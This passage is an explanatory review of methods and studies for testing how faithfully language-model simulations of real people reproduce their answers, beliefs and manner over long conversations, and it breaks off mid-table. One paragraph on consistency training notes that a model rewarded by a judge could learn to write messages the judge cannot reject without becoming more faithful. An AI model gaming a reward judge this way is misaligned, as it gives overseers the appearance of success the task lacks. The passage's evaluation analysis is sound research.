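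Retest agreement is a useful ceiling, but a simulation can exceed it. Suppose the sister says yes to a certain question 80% of the time and no otherwise. Two of her answers will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A simulation that always says yes will match her 80% of the time, so its normalized accuracy will be 0.80/0.68, or 1.18, even though it doesn't reproduce the variability in her answers.

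The ceiling also depends on how long researchers wait before repeating the questions. People still remember their answers after a few minutes, but some will have changed their minds after a few years, and predicting that change is a different task for a simulation. Testers should use the same interval when comparing two simulations.

### A thousand interviews

The agent that the Scientific American journalist met came from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the study that started most of this work. An automated voice interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions, and the transcripts averaged 6,491 words. A language model read each person's whole transcript and then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running opinion survey, as that person. The people answered the same questions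 twice, two weeks apart.

The simulations matched 68.85% of people's answers, and people matched 81.25% of their own. Normalized accuracy was 0.85, a figure that later papers and companies often repeat. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71, so the interview added 14 points. On personality questionnaires, the simulated trait scores correlated at 0.78 with the real ones, or 0.80 after normalization.

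The simulations did less well in five economic games, in which people decided how much real money to keep, share or entrust to a stranger. The normalized correlation was 0.66, and simulations based on interviews did not predict the amounts significantly more accurately than those based on basic demographic facts.

In autumn 2026, Park and colleagues released a revised version, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. It leaves out 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions and adds a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. Some of its simulations also use the person's other survey answers as input.

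| Information about the person | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic demographic facts | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |
| Retest agreement | 79.5% | 79.5% |

Opus 5.5 scores about four points higher than GPT-4o on every row, including the one with only demographic facts. Adding the interview raises GPT-4o's score by 9.4 points and Opus 5.5's by 9.0. So Opus 5.5 seems better at predicting how Americans of a given kind answer surveys, but the interview improves its predictions no more than it improves GPT-4o's.

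With the demographic score as the floor, Opus 5.5 closes 47% of the gap when given only the interview and 65% when also given the survey answers. The normalized scores for the same two simulations are 0.88 and 0.92. This floor is higher than a baseline that uses no information about the person, because the demographics include political ideology, which reveals a good deal about someone.

Part of the interview's benefit comes from the model finding the person's answers in the transcript. When a model read 200 of the transcripts, it found that the interview stated the person's answer to 10.5% of the survey questions and stated or implied it for 41.4%. For example, one participant mentioned being on disability for 17 years, which settles whether they have a supervisor at work. Answers were stated or implied for about 70% of questions on facts and behavior but only about a quarter of those on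 political and moral attitudes. A test with mostly factual questions could therefore make a simulation of the sister look much better at predicting her opinions than it is. The interviews still helped by about 5 points on questions whose answers were neither stated nor clearly implied in the transcript.

Three of the researchers have since founded a company that sells simulations of human behavior. The team designed the study and collected the data before the company was founded, and made the revisions afterward.

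### New questions for the same people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the *Twin-2K-500* simulations a harder test by inviting the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods, online privacy and the sharing of misinformation. They registered 164 outcomes in advance, and 1,784 people took part. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each participant, with different amounts of information about that person.

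| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full profile made the model only 0.014 more accurate than no profile, and the difference between the full profile and the 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant. The people answered these questions only once, so the studies have no measure of retest agreement. If retest agreement were about 0.817, as in *Twin-2K-500*, normalized accuracy would be 0.92, but the full profile would close only 0.17 of the gap between no-profile accuracy and retest agreement.

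Averages were not very accurate either. For a typical question, the average simulated answer was about a third of a standard deviation from the average real one. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate as averaging the answers of ten real people, which would be cheaper for many surveys than building 1,784 simulations.

### High accuracy with low correlation

The correlation in the table measures how well the simulations reproduce differences between people. For each question, the researchers correlate people's real answers with their simulations' answers. The correlation is high when people who gave higher answers have simulations that did too. The researchers then average the correlations over the questions.

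This can differ from accuracy. In a made-up example, four people rate how much they enjoy parties on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Sister | Brother | Friend 1 | Friend 2 | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | | |
| Simulations A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.92 | None |
| Simulations B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 1 |

Simulations A give everyone the average answer. They are never off by more than a point, so their accuracy is high, but they don't show who likes parties more. Simulations B put the four people in the right order but are two points too low for each of them. People's answers to most survey questions are fairly close together, so a model that gives the typical answer will look accurate.

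Something similar happened with a real question about feeling a lack of control. Using the full profile instead of demographic facts alone raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

A correlation of 0.2 means that the simulations account for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the differences between people. Without a profile, the model's correlation was less than half as high, and it was above zero only because some people saw different versions of a question.

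Readers also need to check whether a correlation was calculated across games or across people. The 0.66 for the economic games compared one person's choices across five games with the simulation's choices across the same five. A simulation can score well on this measure by giving more in the games where people generally give more. In the revised version, Park and colleagues also calculated the correlation across people within each game. It averaged 0.11 for the interview simulations with Opus 5.5, while people's own choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.44. No one said in their interview how they would play, and only about one in twenty transcripts contained any basis for predicting it.

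Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same pattern with newer open models. Correlations across questions for one person were medium to large, but correlations across people for one question were mostly below 0.3. For about half the tasks, the correlations across people were within the range random answers would produce.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues went on to look for systematic ways in which the simulations differed from the people, and describe five.

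The simulations' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Even when the model was given full profiles, its answers were closer to those it gave with no profile (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people it was simulating (0.252).

They were closest to simulations given only demographic facts (0.132), which suggests stereotyping. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*, a news release for the study's 2026 publication in *Science Advances*, describes this as answering like an average "woman" rather than an individual one. Accuracy tended to be higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

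The simulations' opinions also leaned toward more trust in other people, less objection to targeted advertising and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring than their human counterparts expressed.

Finally, the simulations were too rational and knew too much. In the earlier *Twin-2K-500* study, researchers tried to sway guesses about how many African countries belong to the United Nations. This worked on people, but 98.8% of the simulations gave the right number, 54. On another question, about 45% of people refused a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk, compared with only 4% of the simulations.

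It is fair to describe the default assistant as well-informed, trusting and comfortable with technology. Peng and colleagues can't say whether these leanings come from the model's training text, human feedback or its standing instructions. But if a simulated sister wrongly shows them at turn 1, that initial error looks just like reversion to the default assistant.

### Richer profiles and newer models

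The correlations could be low because people answer partly at random, and no simulation could predict random differences between them. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this by splitting each answer into the average answer to the question and the person's deviation from it. People in *Twin-2K-500* answered some questions twice, so the researchers could also estimate how much of the deviations was stable.

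About 61% of the variance in the deviations was stable and 39% was noise. The simulations explained 5.3% of the variance, so most of what they missed was stable. General tendencies, such as rating everything a little higher than one's friends do, made up only 6.4 points of the 61. The other 54.8 points came from particular reactions to particular questions, such as loving karaoke and hating board games. The simulations recovered about a third of the general tendencies and a tenth of the particular reactions. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the particular reactions.

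Ahn and colleagues also introduced a floor that is harder to beat than the no-person baseline. They predicted each person's answer with the average of other people's real answers to the question. This beat the simulations in all four datasets they examined:

| Dataset | Simulations | Average answer of other people |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' studies | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| *Twin-2K-500* | 72.7 | 75.6 |
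| An American election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| 40 social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 |

In *Twin-2K-500*, where retest agreement was 81.6 by the same calculation, the simulations' share of the gap above this floor is about −0.5. The comparison is a little unfair, because the average uses real answers to the same question and the language model had none. The profiles still gave the simulations some information about each person, but too little to make up for the model's mistakes about the average. When Ahn and colleagues shuffled the predictions among the people in Peng and colleagues' studies, the variance explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing.

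In the same studies, adding information to the profile improved the language model's predictions, with diminishing returns. The variance explained rose from 0.1% with no profile to 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with over 500 answers. An ordinary statistical model trained on the same profiles explained 9.0%, though it also learned from other people's answers to each question. The profiles therefore contain more information about people than the language model used.

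Changing the model did not help in these studies. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two others all explained less than GPT-4.1. Zhang and Ma tested models as recent as DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4 on the *Twin-2K-500* tasks and got accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%, compared with 71.7% for GPT-4.1 mini in the original study. Neither comparison includes the strongest models of late 2026. The results for Opus 5.5 suggest that those stronger models would score higher, but that the no-person baseline would rise too.

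Further training on people's answers gives mixed results. For GPT-4.1, it widened the spread of the simulated answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the simulations became worse at predicting each person's reactions, which means that most of the added variation was assigned to the wrong people. Park and colleagues had more success with Qwen 3.5 27B, which reached 75.2% on the opinion survey after training, more than Opus 5.5 did without it. However, their model had trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. In the collection of social science experiments, a model trained on 170 of the studies explained 7.6% of the deviations in those studies but 0.7% in 40 new ones, so a builder can't rely on the larger figure for questions the real person hasn't been asked.

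Survey researchers want to know whether simulations can replace some real respondents. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) defines statistical substitutability as how far simulated answers can reduce the number of real answers needed for a valid conclusion. Researchers can correct a simulation's average error with a small sample of real answers, but the correction can't add information about individuals that the simulation lacks. In the ideal case, with unlimited simulated answers, a correlation of *r* between simulated and real answers reduces the variance of an estimated average by the fraction *r*². If *r* = 0.2, adding simulated answers to 100 real ones gives about the same precision as 104 real answers alone.

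Wang, Hunt and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioral studies from *Twin-2K-500*. They added another, on how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, that should have favored the simulations. Newer models and fuller profiles improved some scores but did not reliably reduce the number of real respondents needed.

### Where simulations do well

Supporters of these simulations argue that critics hold them to the wrong standard. No set of answers captures a whole person, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out, and a simulation only has to be close enough to be useful. This argument is fair when an average is enough, as it may be for a company testing which of ten slogans people like best, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what his sister thinks.

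Park and colleagues have a stronger reply, since they repeated several of Peng and colleagues' tests with better information. When Opus 5.5 had only demographic facts, it agreed with a generic simulation on 75% of questions and with the real person on 61%, so the criticism held. When it had the interview and the other survey answers, it agreed with the generic simulation on 64% and with the person on 73%. Across eight measures of distortion, the additional information closed about half of the gap between the simulated and human values. Excessive rationality in the economic games did not decrease, and none of the distortions disappeared.

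The two groups asked different kinds of questions, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Park and colleagues' model had access to a person's answers to most of an opinion survey when it predicted another answer from the same survey. Peng and colleagues often asked about things the profile didn't cover. Relevance also matters within a single dataset. Ahn and colleagues found that the simulations recovered 13.4 points of variance in people's particular reactions on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4 points on 29 questions outside that task, although people's reactions were about equally stable in both. Zhang and Ma found that predicting personality answers from only the most relevant parts of a profile worked nearly as well as using the whole profile.

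In Peng and colleagues' studies, correlations were higher than average for questions about reasoning, technology, personality and conflict. They were lower for political questions and for questions where one answer was more socially acceptable than the other. The result for politics seems to contradict the one for policy support, possibly because the profiles recorded party and ideology, which bear more directly on support for a policy than on other political judgments.

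This suggests that a simulation built from the sister's messages will be more accurate on some topics than others. Ten years of jokes, family plans and complaints about work could make it quite good at guessing whether she would take a new job, yet leave it no better than a stranger at guessing her views on inheritance tax. A tester should therefore report scores by topic and note whether the messages mention each one. If the sister can't answer the questions herself, relatives can try to answer for her, but that is a different and weaker test.

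### What a flat curve can hide

None of these studies measures drift. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls the work of Park and colleagues the strongest evidence that simulations resemble their targets, but notes that it covers recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks, not interaction or change over time. A tester could adapt their method to measure drift by asking the same held-out questions at several points in a saved conversation, but the low starting scores would make the results easy to misread.

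In this made-up example, the no-person baseline is 66% and the sister's retest agreement is 80%, as before. Two simulations of the sister each answer the same questions at turns 1 and 40.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 40 | Fall | Share of the gap, turn 1 | Share of the gap, turn 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation A | 67% | 66% | 1 point | 0.07 | 0 |
| Simulation B | 76% | 71% | 5 points | 0.71 | 0.36 |

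A has lost all its information about the sister, while B has kept half and is still the better likeness, even though A looks much more stable on raw accuracy. With 200 questions, A would get only two fewer right, which could easily happen by chance. A careless tester would see a flat curve and report that A doesn't drift.

The tester should therefore measure the no-person baseline first. If the simulation scores barely above it at turn 1, a drift test on those questions isn't worth running. The tester should measure the baseline again at turn 40, as with the unprompted reference in a test of reversion.

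It also helps to choose questions that the sister answers differently from most people. If she agrees with nearly everyone that parking fines are annoying, her simulation can turn into the average person without changing its answer. Some of her answers will be unusual only by accident, though, and she will give more ordinary ones next time. The tester can avoid this problem by using her first set of answers to choose the questions and her second set to score the simulation.

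A further safeguard is to compare the simulation's answers with other people's, similar to the shuffling that Ahn and colleagues did. Suppose that at turn 1 the simulation matches 70% of the sister's answers and, on average, 62% of her friends'. At turn 40 it still matches 70% of hers, but now also 70% of theirs. Its accuracy is unchanged, but it has lost answers that were distinctively hers and gained an equal number that she shares with her friends.

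Another reason steady answers are weak evidence is that models repeat themselves more than people do. A simulated sister who gives the same answer at turns 1, 20 and 40 may be more consistent than the real one. When Park and colleagues ran the interview simulations of 200 people twice with Opus 5.5, the two runs agreed on 96% of the opinion questions, while the people's own two sets of answers agreed on 80%. In the economic games, the simulations repeated 89% of their choices and the people repeated 53%.

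## Checking whether beliefs hold through a conversation

Repeating a survey at turn 40 shows whether a simulation still gives the same answers when asked. But in an ordinary chat, beliefs mostly come up unprompted, in a remark about a cousin's debts or a neighbor's politics. To find out whether those beliefs hold, a tester has to extract them from what the simulation writes and compare them. The long conversations researchers have checked this way all come from invented characters, while the best evidence on how real people's beliefs change comes from questionnaires.

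### Scoring contradictions

The tester first splits each message into claims, which are short statements that could be true or false on their own. For example, "i lent him money twice and he never paid me back" contains two claims. A language model then labels each pair of claims as agreeing, conflicting or unrelated. "I lent him money twice" conflicts with "I've never lent anyone money", agrees with "he has borrowed from me before" and is unrelated to "I hate mushrooms".

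Nearly all pairs of claims are unrelated, so the conflict rate depends heavily on whether the tester counts them. If a simulated sister writes 40 messages with three claims in each, her 120 claims form 7,140 pairs. If 7,000 of those are unrelated, 100 agree and 40 conflict, conflicts make up 0.6% of all pairs but 29% of related pairs. The rate among related pairs is more informative, because the rate among all pairs falls whenever the conversation covers more topics. A judge model that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated pairs would add 70 false conflicts to the 40 real ones, so someone should read the flagged pairs.

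The software needs to keep each claim's date and conditions. If it drops the times, "I'm starving" at noon will wrongly seem to conflict with "I'm full" at two.

Real people contradict themselves too. The real sister may swear off wine on Sunday and open a bottle on Tuesday. The tester should therefore score her held-out conversations the same way and use her conflict rate as the target. A simulation that never contradicts itself may be less like her than one that sometimes does.

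### Three measures of consistency

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler version, asking a judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, for a yes-or-no verdict on whole messages. The simulated people were invented therapy patients, students and casual chat partners, and the conversations ran from 10 to 60 messages.

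Let *P* be the profile, *r*₁ to *r_T* the simulation's messages, and *J* the verdict, which is 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent. The first measure compares each message with the profile:

profile consistency = (1/*T*) Σ *J*(*P*, *rₜ*).

Another compares each message with all the simulation's earlier ones and counts it as inconsistent if it conflicts with any of them:

self-consistency = (1/(*T* − 1)) Σ min *J*(*rᵢ*, *rₜ*), with the minimum taken over all *i* < *t* and the sum from *t* = 2.

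For the last, the judge model writes *K* multiple-choice questions from the profile, with reference answers *aₖ*. The simulation answers them after each turn, and the judge checks its answers *âₜₖ*:

question consistency = (1/(*TK*)) Σ Σ *J*(*aₖ*, *âₜₖ*).

Suppose a simulation writes five messages, and one contradicts the profile. Its profile consistency is 4/5, or 0.8. If the fourth message conflicts with the second and no others conflict, its self-consistency is 3/4, or 0.75. If the simulation answers five questions after each message and gets two of the 25 answers wrong, its question consistency is 23/25, or 0.92.

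One of the published conversations shows how the measures can disagree. Ethan's profile describes a man from Wisconsin who works on sustainability at a brewery. In his first message, he said he came from the Pacific Northwest and worked in search and rescue. The judge marked this as a contradiction, along with his next message, about rappelling down a cliff to save a hiker. He then described his five years with the rescue organization and its work on wilderness education. The judge accepted this because it assessed each message separately, and an interest in conservation fits the profile. Ethan scored 0.6, although he never returned to the job in his profile. His messages were also fairly consistent with each other, so a self-consistency check could have missed the problem.

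A model may often depart from its profile while staying consistent with itself. As conversations with two of the models grew longer, profile consistency gradually fell while self-consistency rose. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that messages that depart from the profile tend to agree with one another, and conclude that self-consistency is an unreliable measure on its own.

Self-consistency can also fall as a conversation gets longer even if the simulation hasn't changed, because each new message has more earlier messages to conflict with. If each pair of messages has an independent 1% chance of conflicting, the second message has a 99% chance of conflicting with nothing before it, but the fortieth has only a 68% chance (0.99³⁹). A tester who plots self-consistency against turn number should compare every message with the same number of earlier ones.

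### What training on consistency achieved

Abdulhai and colleagues then used profile consistency as a reward. They trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of messages that earn high scores. The trained model contradicted its profiles much less often:

| Invented persona | Profile consistency before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Partner in casual chat | 0.62 | 0.98 |
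| Student | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Therapy patient | 0.66 | 0.90 |

Ordinary further training on example conversations did equally well for casual chat (0.98) but made the patients worse (0.56).

The patients are also the clearest case of drift. Before training, their average score was 0.74 in conversations of 10 messages and 0.57 in conversations of 60. After training, the scores were 0.95 and 0.88. The score fell less with length after training, but this could be due to chance because the trained model had only about ten conversations at each length. In casual chat, the untrained model's score rose with length, from 0.49 to 0.71, so longer conversations do not always make a persona less consistent.

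These averages cover whole conversations, so they hide how low the scores were in late messages. The untrained patients averaged 0.64 over 40 messages and 0.57 over 60. If the first 40 messages of the longer conversations scored the same as the shorter conversations, the last 20 must have averaged about 0.44.

The gains are large, but the same measure, scored by the same judge, served as both the reward and the test. A model trained this way could learn to write messages with nothing for the judge to reject, for instance by mentioning the profile often and adding few new details. According to the paper, human ratings of the trained models' conversations support the improvement. The published scores after training cover only the profile measure, so they don't show whether the other two measures improved.

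### Perfect scores for the wrong person

All three measures test consistency rather than fidelity, and an invented conversation shows how far apart the two can be.

Suppose the sister's profile accurately describes her as a generous nurse who is close to her family. Her brother mentions that their cousin wants to borrow £500, and the simulation replies, "course ill help him, hes family". Twenty turns later he brings up the loan again, and the simulation suggests hearing the cousin out before deciding. At turn 40 it writes that supporting family matters, and that a small loan with a clear repayment plan could work for everyone. Whenever the tester asks how she treats relatives in need, the simulation picks "generously" from the list.

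The simulation scores 1 on all three measures because nothing here conflicts with the profile, the messages don't conflict with each other, and every answer is correct. But the real sister has lent this cousin money twice and never got it back. She would drive him to job interviews all week, but she wouldn't lend him money again. The first reply could have been hers, while the last reads like the default assistant, so the simulation has drifted without contradicting anything.

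The profile is too general to rule out the wrong answer. A more detailed one would, but no profile covers everything the sister might be asked. The tester therefore needs the sister's own answers to some questions the profile doesn't settle, such as what she would do about the cousin.

### When self-descriptions stay the same

A model can answer repeated questions from its instructions especially easily when it receives the profile again with each question, as it did in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues. The simulated sister could then pick "generously" at turn 40 even if nothing she had written in the past hour was generous.

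*Stable Personas*, the study of invented people with ADHD symptoms, measured how much self-description and behavior can differ. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues ran 1,370 conversations with a neutral partner. The table gives average self-ratings and observer ratings out of 36, with higher scores meaning more symptoms.

| Persona | Questionnaire, turn 6 | Questionnaire, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
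|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many symptoms | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate symptoms | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Few symptoms | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No persona | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

For the two stronger personas, the questionnaire answers stayed level while the visible symptoms faded. The change in symptoms depended on the model. For the personas with many symptoms, observer ratings fell by 5.5 points with GPT 5.1 and by 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For those with moderate symptoms, Gemini 3 Pro's ratings rose slightly. Conversations also became less alike. The standard deviation of observer ratings for the strongest persona grew from 2.5 to 3.9, so some simulations must have faded much more than the average.

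In the bottom row, models with no persona gave themselves about 15 points, close to the 17 for moderate symptoms, although observers saw hardly any symptoms in what they wrote. If a persona with moderate symptoms had reverted completely to the default assistant, its questionnaire score might have dropped by only two points, so its steady score is almost no evidence against reversion. The score for the persona with many symptoms is more informative, because 28 is far from 15.

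The observers were themselves language models, but their ratings seem sound. Their average ratings of 20 written accounts of a working day agreed closely with those of five psychologists (0.95, where 1 is perfect). However, this check used single texts, and judging a conversation may be harder.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found the same split between observer ratings and self-ratings in their later study of simulated students, although the judges read only the latest three turns and the model filled in the questionnaire on a copy of the conversation. For students with moderate symptoms, observer ratings fell by 2.8 points in open conversation and self-ratings fell by 0.3. A workplace version showed the same pattern.

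In that study, too, the questionnaire could not distinguish simulated students with moderate ADHD symptoms from those given no ADHD description. In single descriptions of a school day, the two groups rated themselves at 18.0 and 18.2, respectively, while observers rated them at 16.6 and 4.4.

The symptoms may have faded partly because the conversation offered fewer occasions to show them, since the fading nearly disappeared when a script kept bringing up school situations. But the user sees only what the simulation writes, so if the simulated sister is still blunt in a questionnaire but not in the chat, her brother doesn't experience her bluntness.

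To test a belief, the tester can ask for a decision that depends on it without naming it. The model can answer "Do you think people should lend money to relatives?" by restating the profile, but to answer "He's asking for £500 again, what do I tell him?" about a relative, it has to apply the person's belief to a specific case. If the answer to the direct question stays the same during the conversation while the advice changes, the belief has stopped guiding what the simulation writes.

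### When a person would change their mind

The checks so far count every change against the simulation, even if the real person might have changed too. If the brother explains that the cousin has paid off his other debts and started a new job, the real sister might relent, and a simulation that still refused would be consistent but wrong. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may penalize justified changes of tone or opinion. Another judge model rated their trained simulations for adaptivity, giving the therapy patients 40%, the chat partners 72% and the students 75%. The paper gives no scores from before training, so it isn't clear whether training made the patients more rigid.

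Simulations can also change too easily. Abdulhai and colleagues describe simulated patients who go from clinical depression to cheerfulness within a few turns of talking to a therapist. To tell a justified change from an unjustified one, a tester needs to know how much the real person would change.

In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) collected this kind of evidence from real people. They asked participants about universal healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning rules that allow taller apartment buildings. Each participant rated their support for a policy from 1 to 10, then again after reading about a new situation, such as rents falling by 10 to 15% after the city allowed more apartments. Participants also rated how much reasons such as traffic or privacy mattered to them in that situation, and a chatbot interviewed them about their views. After quality checks, 54 of more than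 120 participants remained.

Models then had to infer a person's current beliefs, such as whether they thought more reliable technology would increase support for cameras, and predict their ratings in the new situations. A predicted rating counted as correct if it was within 2 points on the 10-point scale or 1 point on the 5-point scale. To measure self-agreement, the researchers asked some participants again after two weeks.

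| Source of the answers | Current beliefs | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with demographic facts only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o with the interview and survey answers too | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| The most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

For new situations, GPT-4o's share of the gap between floor and ceiling, with the demographic score as the floor, is

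(63.11 − 39.83) / (85.66 − 39.83) = 0.51.

The three figures come from the same task and scoring rule, but GPT-4o's scores cover all 54 participants, while the self-agreement figure covers only the 13 whose repeat answers the researchers kept. The self-agreement ceiling has a 95% interval of 80.9% to 90.4%, which would put the share between 0.46 and 0.57.

The choice of floor matters far more. GPT-4o did worse than random guessing when given only demographic facts, so 39.8% is a very low floor. If the floor is instead the score from always giving the most common answer, the share drops to 0.18 for responses to new situations, compared with 0.47 for current beliefs. By this stricter standard, GPT-4o captured much less of what was distinctive in people's responses to new situations than in their present views.

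The interview gave GPT-4o information about the individual. When the model received somebody else's interview on the same topic, its accuracy on new situations fell to 39.3%, about the same as with demographic facts alone. The person's own interview on a different topic was only slightly better, at 44.6%. Longer interviews didn't improve accuracy, which was 64.2% with five questions and answers and 63.1% with the full interview. A simulation built on hours of talk about someone's health may therefore be a poor guide to how she would respond to an argument about housing.

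### Whether someone moves and which way

A model can wrongly predict that a person's view won't change, or it can predict a change in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues scored these errors separately. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a person's rating would change only 49% of the time, which is about chance. When it predicted a change and the person did change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. People's own repeat answers scored 80% and 97% on the same two measures. The other models showed a similar pattern, and the researchers conclude that models tend to predict too little change.

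The 89% is less impressive than it looks, because it leaves out every change that the model failed to predict. The study's combined score gives 70% of the weight to direction and 30% to whether a change occurred, so GPT-4o gets 77% on healthcare despite being at chance on the second, more basic question. A tester should report the two scores separately.

These results come from predicting how participants reacted to written scenarios, not from conversations in which someone argued with them. The published instructions also have the model analyze a participant as a psychologist would, rather than speak as that participant. These differences may explain why the predictive models changed too little while the simulated therapy patients recovered too fast. Chat models tend to go along with the person they are talking to, so a therapist who keeps encouraging a patient puts pressure on the model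 that a written scenario does not.

### Comparing movement with movement

A practical rule follows: compare how far the simulation moves under an argument with how far the person moves under the same argument. If both rate their agreement with a statement before and after, then

movement error = (simulation after − simulation before) − (person after − person before).

In this made-up example, a woman and three simulations of her rate their support for taller apartment buildings from 1 to 10, before and after her brother argues that the buildings would lower her rent.

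| | Before | After | Movement | Movement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sister | 4 | 6 | +2 | |
| Simulation A | 4 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Simulation B | 4 | 9 | +5 | +3 |
| Simulation C | 7 | 9 | +2 | 0 |

Simulation A would pass any consistency test, but it ends up further from the sister than it began. Simulation B yields to the argument more than she does. Simulation C hasn't drifted, because it responds to the argument as she does and its 3-point error was there from the start.

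Ratings also change without any argument. The tester should therefore have both the sister and the simulation go through a conversation of the same length that doesn't touch on housing, and subtract any change that occurs there. Including a weak argument and plain nagging ("oh come on, just agree with me") also helps. If the sister changes her rating only for good reasons and the simulation changes its rating under any pressure, a test with one good argument would miss the difference.

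The tester can return the simulation to a saved point as often as necessary, but the sister can hear an argument for the first time only once. She should therefore respond to many different arguments, each on a separate issue. Suppose she hears 20 and changes her rating after 8. The simulation changes its rating after 4 of those 8 and after 1 of the other 12. It is right about whether she changes in 15 of the 20 cases, or 75%, and right about the direction in all 4 cases where both change. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a simulation that never changed its rating would get 60% on the first, and this one missed half of her changes.

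## Judgments by people who know the person

One of the sister's friends might read a message and know at once that she didn't write it, without being able to explain why. Word counts and survey questions cover only what a tester has thought to measure. An acquaintance judge, someone who knows the target person and judges whether words are theirs, can react to anything in the text. In three studies, such judges assessed simulations of real people. The longest conversations lasted ten minutes, so the results show how good the likeness is near the start but not whether it lasts.

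### Three ways to ask a friend

The most direct way is to have a friend chat with a single partner and then ask the friend whether it was the person. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) did this with 12 people and 114 judges, each of whom knew the person at least slightly. Each chat lasted three minutes and started from a set topic. Some topics, such as a favorite vacation, required personal knowledge, while others, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, did not. The software imitated the person's typing speed and added random pauses so that timing wouldn't reveal the simulation. Judges knew they might be talking to an AI.

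| Partner | Chats | Taken for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions and memory | 93 | 5.4% |
| o1, instructions and memory | 90 | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructions and memory | 96 | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 500 examples, with memory | 94 | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the full set of messages | 93 | 42.1% |
| The same, with memory | 108 | 44.4% |
| The real person | 285 | 70.5% |

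The best simulation passed for the person in 44.44% of its chats, while the real people passed for themselves in only 70.53%. A small model trained on only 500 examples of someone's messages did as well as the best model that worked from instructions.

The benefit of memory is less certain. The memory system summarized years of messages and let the model look up the details behind the summaries. On a scale from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human), the average rating with memory rose from 3.50 to 4.17 on personal topics and fell from 3.48 to 3.19 on general topics. The standard errors of these averages are between 0.17 and 0.29, so the increase is only suggestive and the decrease could easily be chance.

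A second way is to have friends rank several replies to the same message. Guo and colleagues used 60 prompts, half of them everyday chat and half questions about opinions, and mixed the volunteer's real reply to each with five simulated ones. The seven friends had known the volunteer for at least three years, and none was an immediate relative. They preferred the real replies to the best simulation's (*p* = 0.006), while the five strangers preferred one simulation's replies to the real ones. Both preferences were statistically significant.

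In the friends' rankings, retrieval with further training beat retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons and training alone in 61%. Training helped with tone and retrieval with content, as in the answers to a question about favorite movies. Training alone produced "I'm into mysteries and sci-fi. What about you?" Retrieval alone produced an answer that named *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like an individual. The tests behind these comparisons overstate the certainty of the results because they treat every judgment as independent, although the same few people made them all.

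The third way is to have the friend talk to two partners who both claim to be the same person. Wellyanto and colleagues call this the Personal Imitation Game. They first ran it without AI, in ten groups of three people who knew each other well. In each group, one person was the judge, one behaved naturally and one imitated the person behaving naturally. The group had up to ten minutes to discuss a problem such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The researchers then recruited 20 friends of the lead author, who had known him for between 2 and 13 years, and secretly introduced a simulation of him.

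| The two partners | Rounds | Judges' choice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real person and a friend imitating them | 30 | The person, 17 times | 39–73% |
| The simulation and a friend imitating the author | 10 | The simulation, 7 times | 40–89% |
| The author and his simulation | 20 | The author, 13 times | 43–82% |

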